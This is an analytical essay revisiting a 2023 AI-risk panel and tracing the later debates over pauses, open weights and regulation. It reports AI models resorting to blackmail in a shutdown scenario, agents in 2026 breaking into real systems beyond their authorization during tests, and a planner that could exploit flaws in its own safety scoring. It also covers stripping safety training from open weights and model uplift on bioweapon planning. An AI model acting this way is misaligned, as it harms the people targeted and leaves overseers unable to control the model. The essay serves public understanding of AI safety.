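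Harris added that all the other companies' models also resorted to blackmail between 79% and 96% of the time. That range covers only the five models with the highest rates. Anthropic tested 16 models, and some rarely resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had also built the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the rates are weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use. But the behavior shows that a model can act as if it wants to survive even though nobody designed it to.

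### Bubeck's textbooks

Bubeck suggested that if bad behavior can come from the training text, better text might help. That same month he and his colleagues had released phi-1.5, a small language model that learned almost entirely from textbook-like passages written by other language models. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes how they chose 20,000 topics, generated about 20 billion tokens on them, and added 7 billion tokens from an earlier coding model's training data. Only 6 billion of the tokens, all computer code, came from people. With 1.3 billion parameters, phi-1.5 did about as well on tests of common sense as models five times its size.

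According to the viewer's notes, Bubeck showed an example of models' responses and talked about making models smaller and understanding their motivations. The notes don't include the prompt. The most likely match in the paper is a prompt to continue a sentence about what the model would do first as an AI that had just become self-aware. Falcon-7B, trained on web text, wrote that it would try to kill all the humans. Phi-1.5 wrote that it would try to understand the intentions behind the humans' instructions, then digressed to explain theory of mind, the ability to recognize that others have their own thoughts.

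The contrast is less clear with Llama 2, which was also trained on web text but wrote only about wondering what it was made of. The researchers also ran a broader test, using 86 prompts designed to draw out offensive replies. The textbook-trained model, phi-1.5, failed 34 of them, or about 40%, compared with 50 for Falcon and 54 for Llama 2. The researchers wrote the prompts and graded the answers themselves, and the three models differed in size as well as in training data.

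The test supports the narrow claim that developers can change a model's tendencies by changing its training data. I would not infer much about a model's motives from a story it completes, because a model that writes a gentle story about a self-aware AI might still do something harmful when given a task and tools.

### The jet engine comparison

LeCun preferred to build safety into the machine's objectives. He told The Hub that making AI safe was an engineering problem, and that worrying about it in 2023 was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. He said engineers wouldn't build an AI system they couldn't make safe, just as they had given up on nuclear-powered cars. He called the language models of the time "intrinsically unsafe" and admitted that nobody had yet built his alternative.

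Two years later, LeCun used the same comparison in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, recorded in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). He said an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous as your next jetliner was to blow up. Thompson objected that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems already have to pass careful tests, and that chatbots don't because the risk of major harm from them is small.

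The probability is the weak part, because the accident rate for jetliners comes from counting accidents over decades of flights, and there was nothing to count for a design that didn't exist. Aircraft engineers also learned a lot from failures. After two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air in 1954, engineers used the wreckage and pressure tests to trace the cause to metal fatigue. LeCun answers that AI will improve gradually, through systems about as clever as a rat or a cat, which would give engineers time to learn from small failures.

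Engineers can also say what they want from a jet engine and measure whether they got it, but "Don't harm anyone" is much harder to turn into a formula. Bengio compared the problem to writing laws, where people keep finding loopholes however carefully legislators word them.

A planner of the kind LeCun proposes could make the loopholes worse, because it searches for the plan with the best score. Suppose the part that scores plans wrongly rates a harmful plan as excellent only once in every 100,000 plans. A planner that considers a million plans will find about ten of these errors and rank them near the top of its list. Unlike an engine, it would in effect be searching for flaws in its own safety tests. LeCun told Thompson that how to design or train the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem," though he thought it feasible.

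### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from more than one company broke into real computer systems during tests. LeCun told *Fortune* that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do." He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed human oversight and poorly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

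Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly supports him. It covers four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

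But in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the models as well as bad containment, citing their motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The same post mentions a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which a model took unauthorized actions online. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, so bad containment can't have been the cause.

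LeCun's own description is also closer to Russell's coffee robot than he seems to notice. An agent that breaks into a computer because that helps with its assigned task is doing what it was asked, by means its designers failed to rule out, without any wish to dominate anyone. And if the incidents were so easy to prevent, it is unclear why well-funded companies didn't prevent them. Harris would say they were in a hurry. In *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025), he called what social media did a "totally preventable societal catastrophe." Ordinary carelessness would also explain the incidents, and nothing Anthropic has published shows that haste caused the configuration error. In an April 2026 interview, before the incidents came to light, Harris called for "self-improving governance" to keep up with the technology (The Singju Post, 2026).

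Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, have since assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions was low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

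METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

LeCun gave a similar reason for calm in Seoul that October, saying that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, according to Park's report for iNews24. That reason would no longer apply if AI became smart enough, and he told Thompson in 2025 that machines might match or surpass people in nearly every domain within a decade. Their safety would then depend on guardrails that he says nobody has yet worked out how to build.

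## Should AI be slowed or regulated, and should models be open?

Late in the panel, the guests discussed the proposed six-month moratorium and what might justify slowing down. The viewer's notes on the video list these topics but not each guest's answers. LeCun and Harris had both taken sides elsewhere that year. Bubeck's view of a pause is not on record, though others used his work to argue for one.

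### The six-month pause

The proposal came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated March 22, 2023, called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it, including Harris. The letter said the pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and that governments should impose one if the developers didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter cites *Sparks*, the paper by Bubeck's team, as evidence that AI was starting to match people at general tasks.

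The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it didn't want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market. No pause took place. A six-month pause starting on the letter's date would have ended on September 22, the day after the panel.

LeCun had already opposed the proposed six-month pause in April, in a public conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. He called it "a new wave of obscurantism" (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). He wanted governments to regulate AI products that reach the public, as they do drugs, cars and airplanes, but to leave research and development alone. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said that if a small trial of a product did real harm, its maker should stop deploying it. He compared this to early cars, which had bad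 brakes and no seat belts until people gradually fixed those problems.

This is a reasonable rule for cars, but it's harder to apply to AI. LeCun said in the same conversation that OpenAI was doing product development, not research, so his principle may not protect the training runs the letter was about. Products can also do harm before anyone sells them. In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems during tests, before there was a finished product for a regulator to inspect.

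As his one exception to the rule, Ng approved of the limits that biologists placed on some genetic research in 1975, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it escapes. He thought AI was different because a government can make a company shut down its servers. That would work for ChatGPT, but not for a model that thousands of people have copied onto their own machines, which is the kind LeCun wanted companies to publish.

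Ng's practical objection was better. He doubted that competing laboratories and countries would slow down in response to a letter, and they didn't.

### Can governments keep up?

According to the viewer's notes, Harris also used a comparison he often made, of 24th-century technology crashing into 21st-century governance. He meant that lawmakers need years to notice a problem, agree on it and pass a law, and by then the technology has changed. His point had some support. Congress had held numerous hearings on technology companies over the previous five years without passing a comprehensive law on data privacy, social media or competition, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Press Herald that month.

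Europe did better, but its experience still fits Harris's description. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through, and those didn't apply until August 2025.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now makes much the same complaint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But slow institutions are also a reason for caution about new rules, because a legislature that takes four years to write a law may take just as long to correct it.

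### Washington in September 2023

The panel took place during an unusually busy month in Washington. At the Senate's closed forum on September 13, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, and all of the more than 20 executives and advocates raised their hands. According to the Press Herald, they agreed much less about what the government should do, especially about Meta's Llama 2, an open-weights language model. Meta had published the model's trained parameters, so anyone could run and alter it.

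Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training. At a meeting that Zuckerberg attended, Harris said his team had done this to Llama 2, which then answered questions about biological weapons. Zuckerberg replied that people could find the same information online, according to two people familiar with the meeting. Harris said afterwards that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe.'"

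Zuckerberg's prepared speech, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023), was milder than that exchange. He said "we're not zealots about this" and promised to reconsider if the systems got close to superintelligence. He also wanted American companies to set the technical standard, and warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi.

Six days later, LeCun argued for openness before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, though he added that not every model should be open. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, said that talk of democratizing access reminded him of social media companies in the late 1990s, which had promised to work out the guardrails later. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure, like the software that runs the internet, and that open platforms had won there because they were safer and easier to customize (Senate Select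 Committee on Intelligence, 2023). These are reasons a company might want to build on an open model, but they don't show where the guardrails would come from.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who testified beside LeCun, agreed with him about infrastructure but was less convinced about powerful models. Ding preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which outside developers send requests to a model on the company's computers and the company can refuse some requests.

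### The dispute over open weights

LeCun worried most about who would control what people read. He expected everyone to eventually get most of their information through an AI assistant. If a few companies built all the assistants, a small group of engineers would decide what those assistants told billions of people. Fast Company Middle East's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative* reports that he accepted some risk of abuse to avoid this. Open weights let a university or a small country adapt a good model to its own language and values without paying to train one from scratch.

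He also argued that openness makes models safer, because more people can look for flaws. The comparison with open-source software is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can find a flaw by reading billions of parameters the way a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code. Most software users also want to install fixes, while someone who wants a dangerous model will keep the old version. Still, outside researchers can run experiments on open weights that would need the owner's permission on a closed model, and some of what the public knows about the flaws of language models comes from this work.

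Harris argued that nobody can undo a release, and that one malicious user may be enough to cause serious harm. Meta had already learned that a release can't be undone when somebody leaked the original LLaMA, which it had offered to approved researchers early in 2023. In June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg to ask what Meta had done to prevent abuse (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). If ten million people download a model and one in a million wants to use it for mass murder, that makes ten people. But whether those ten are more dangerous than before depends on what the model gives them that a search engine doesn't.

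### Do models add anything to the internet?

Zuckerberg's reply was probably right about Llama 2, a fairly weak model, but it is much less convincing now as a general answer. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Jasper Götting and colleagues asked practical laboratory questions designed to be hard to look up. Expert virologists got about 22% right on questions chosen to suit their specialties. OpenAI's o3 model got about 44%.

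Anthropic ran a trial of its own before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some using only the internet and others also using the model. The plans written with the model scored about two and a half times as high. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would seriously help people trying to acquire such a weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

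But planning laboratory work is different from doing it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues had 153 people with little experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. About 5% of those with language models and about 7% of those with only the internet completed the core series of tasks, so there was no meaningful difference between the groups. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year out of date.

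I think models now help novices find out a good deal more, but as of mid-2025 they did not make novices much more able to use that information. Those three experiments used closed models, whose owners can at least watch for misuse and block it, but the best open models are only some months behind.

### Laws since 2023

The laws passed since the panel include some of what LeCun wanted and some of what Harris wanted. The EU AI Act exempts models built solely for scientific research and has fewer requirements for most open models, but it puts extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models, open or closed. In the United States, President Biden ordered companies in October 2023 to report safety tests of their largest models, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI. California and New York have passed laws that require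 large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome.

### The companies ask to be slowed down

In 2023 most of the pressure for a pause came from outside the leading companies, but by the summer of 2026 a lot of it came from their own employees. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories, who numbered 1,324 by Willison's later count, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI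 development."

The letter is a request for the ability to slow AI development, not for an actual slowdown. Harris blurred this distinction in September, when he described the letter as "saying we need to slow down frontier development," as quoted in *Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls* (2026).

The signatories wanted the government involved because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two labs each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each lab,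 but somebody has to be able to detect racing and impose the penalty. Ng raised the same practical objection, but the signatories took it as a reason to build a system that could detect and penalize racing, rather than as a reason to give up.

Politicians with very different views joined in that September. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called for stronger oversight of AI at the same event, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to agree among themselves on a pacing framework.

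*AI leaders call for a slowdown* (Foster, 2026) reported that Amodei published an essay that month arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law that would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testers, and would let the government block dangerous training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Critics quoted in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) thought his plan would let dangerous work continue. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist.

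At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that they suggested perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of 0.2, its perplexity would be 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, as if it were choosing among five equally likely words.

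Perplexity is an odd basis for limiting the pace of AI development, although measuring it takes little compute. Reasoning models improved enormously through reinforcement learning, which doesn't necessarily make a model better at predicting ordinary text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

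### The case against the slowdown

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that established companies were seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. LeCun had made the same charge in 2023, in a post copied in the forum thread *Regulate Us!*

This charge has some merit, because a large company can pay for risk assessments and resident inspectors more easily than a small one. But a 60-to-90-day wait would most set back the company with the strongest model, so it would be strange for that company to ask for one if its only aim were to stay ahead. The charge is also about motives, and a rule proposed for selfish reasons can still be good.

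LeCun opposed the slowdown at a press event in Seoul in October 2026. According to Park's report for iNews24, he repeated that AI would advance gradually, and added that developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The claim about fine-tuning doesn't fit well with his support for open weights, since users can undo the fine-tuning. He had been more careful in January 2025. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, the journalist Ina Fried asked him how a model could be both open and safe. He described Meta's fine-tuning but said "there is a limit to how well that works."

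Harris has also gone beyond calling for a stop. In his 2025 talk *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, he described two bad outcomes: chaos if everyone gets powerful AI without responsibility for its use, and a dangerous concentration of power if a few companies or governments keep it to themselves. The second is almost exactly what LeCun worries about. Harris wants a narrow path between the two outcomes, starting with legal liability for AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companions for children, none of which would have to wait for a treaty.

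### Who publishes open models now?

Meta no longer leads the open-model movement that LeCun helped it start. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of his appearance at the 2026 VivaTech conference, reports that he and Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, had argued vehemently for releasing Llama 2 until Zuckerberg agreed. By 2025 people inside Meta were talking about restricting what its researchers could publish, which was one of LeCun's reasons for leaving. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, much as he had told the senators it might.

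Chinese laboratories now publish the best open models. This supports Zuckerberg's warning that somebody else would supply them if American companies didn't. A purely American restriction is also less useful now, because a person refused by one company can download a Chinese model. LeCun's answer is Project Tapestry, a plan for institutions in many countries to train a shared open model.

At VivaTech he also accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal." Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," in a statement that Willison quotes. Both sides could be partly right, since a law can make open release impractical without banning it, for instance by requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy.

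The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tried a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, reasoning that users can't easily restore what a model never learned. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above the previous version's 33%, probably because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without making the model less useful to programmers.
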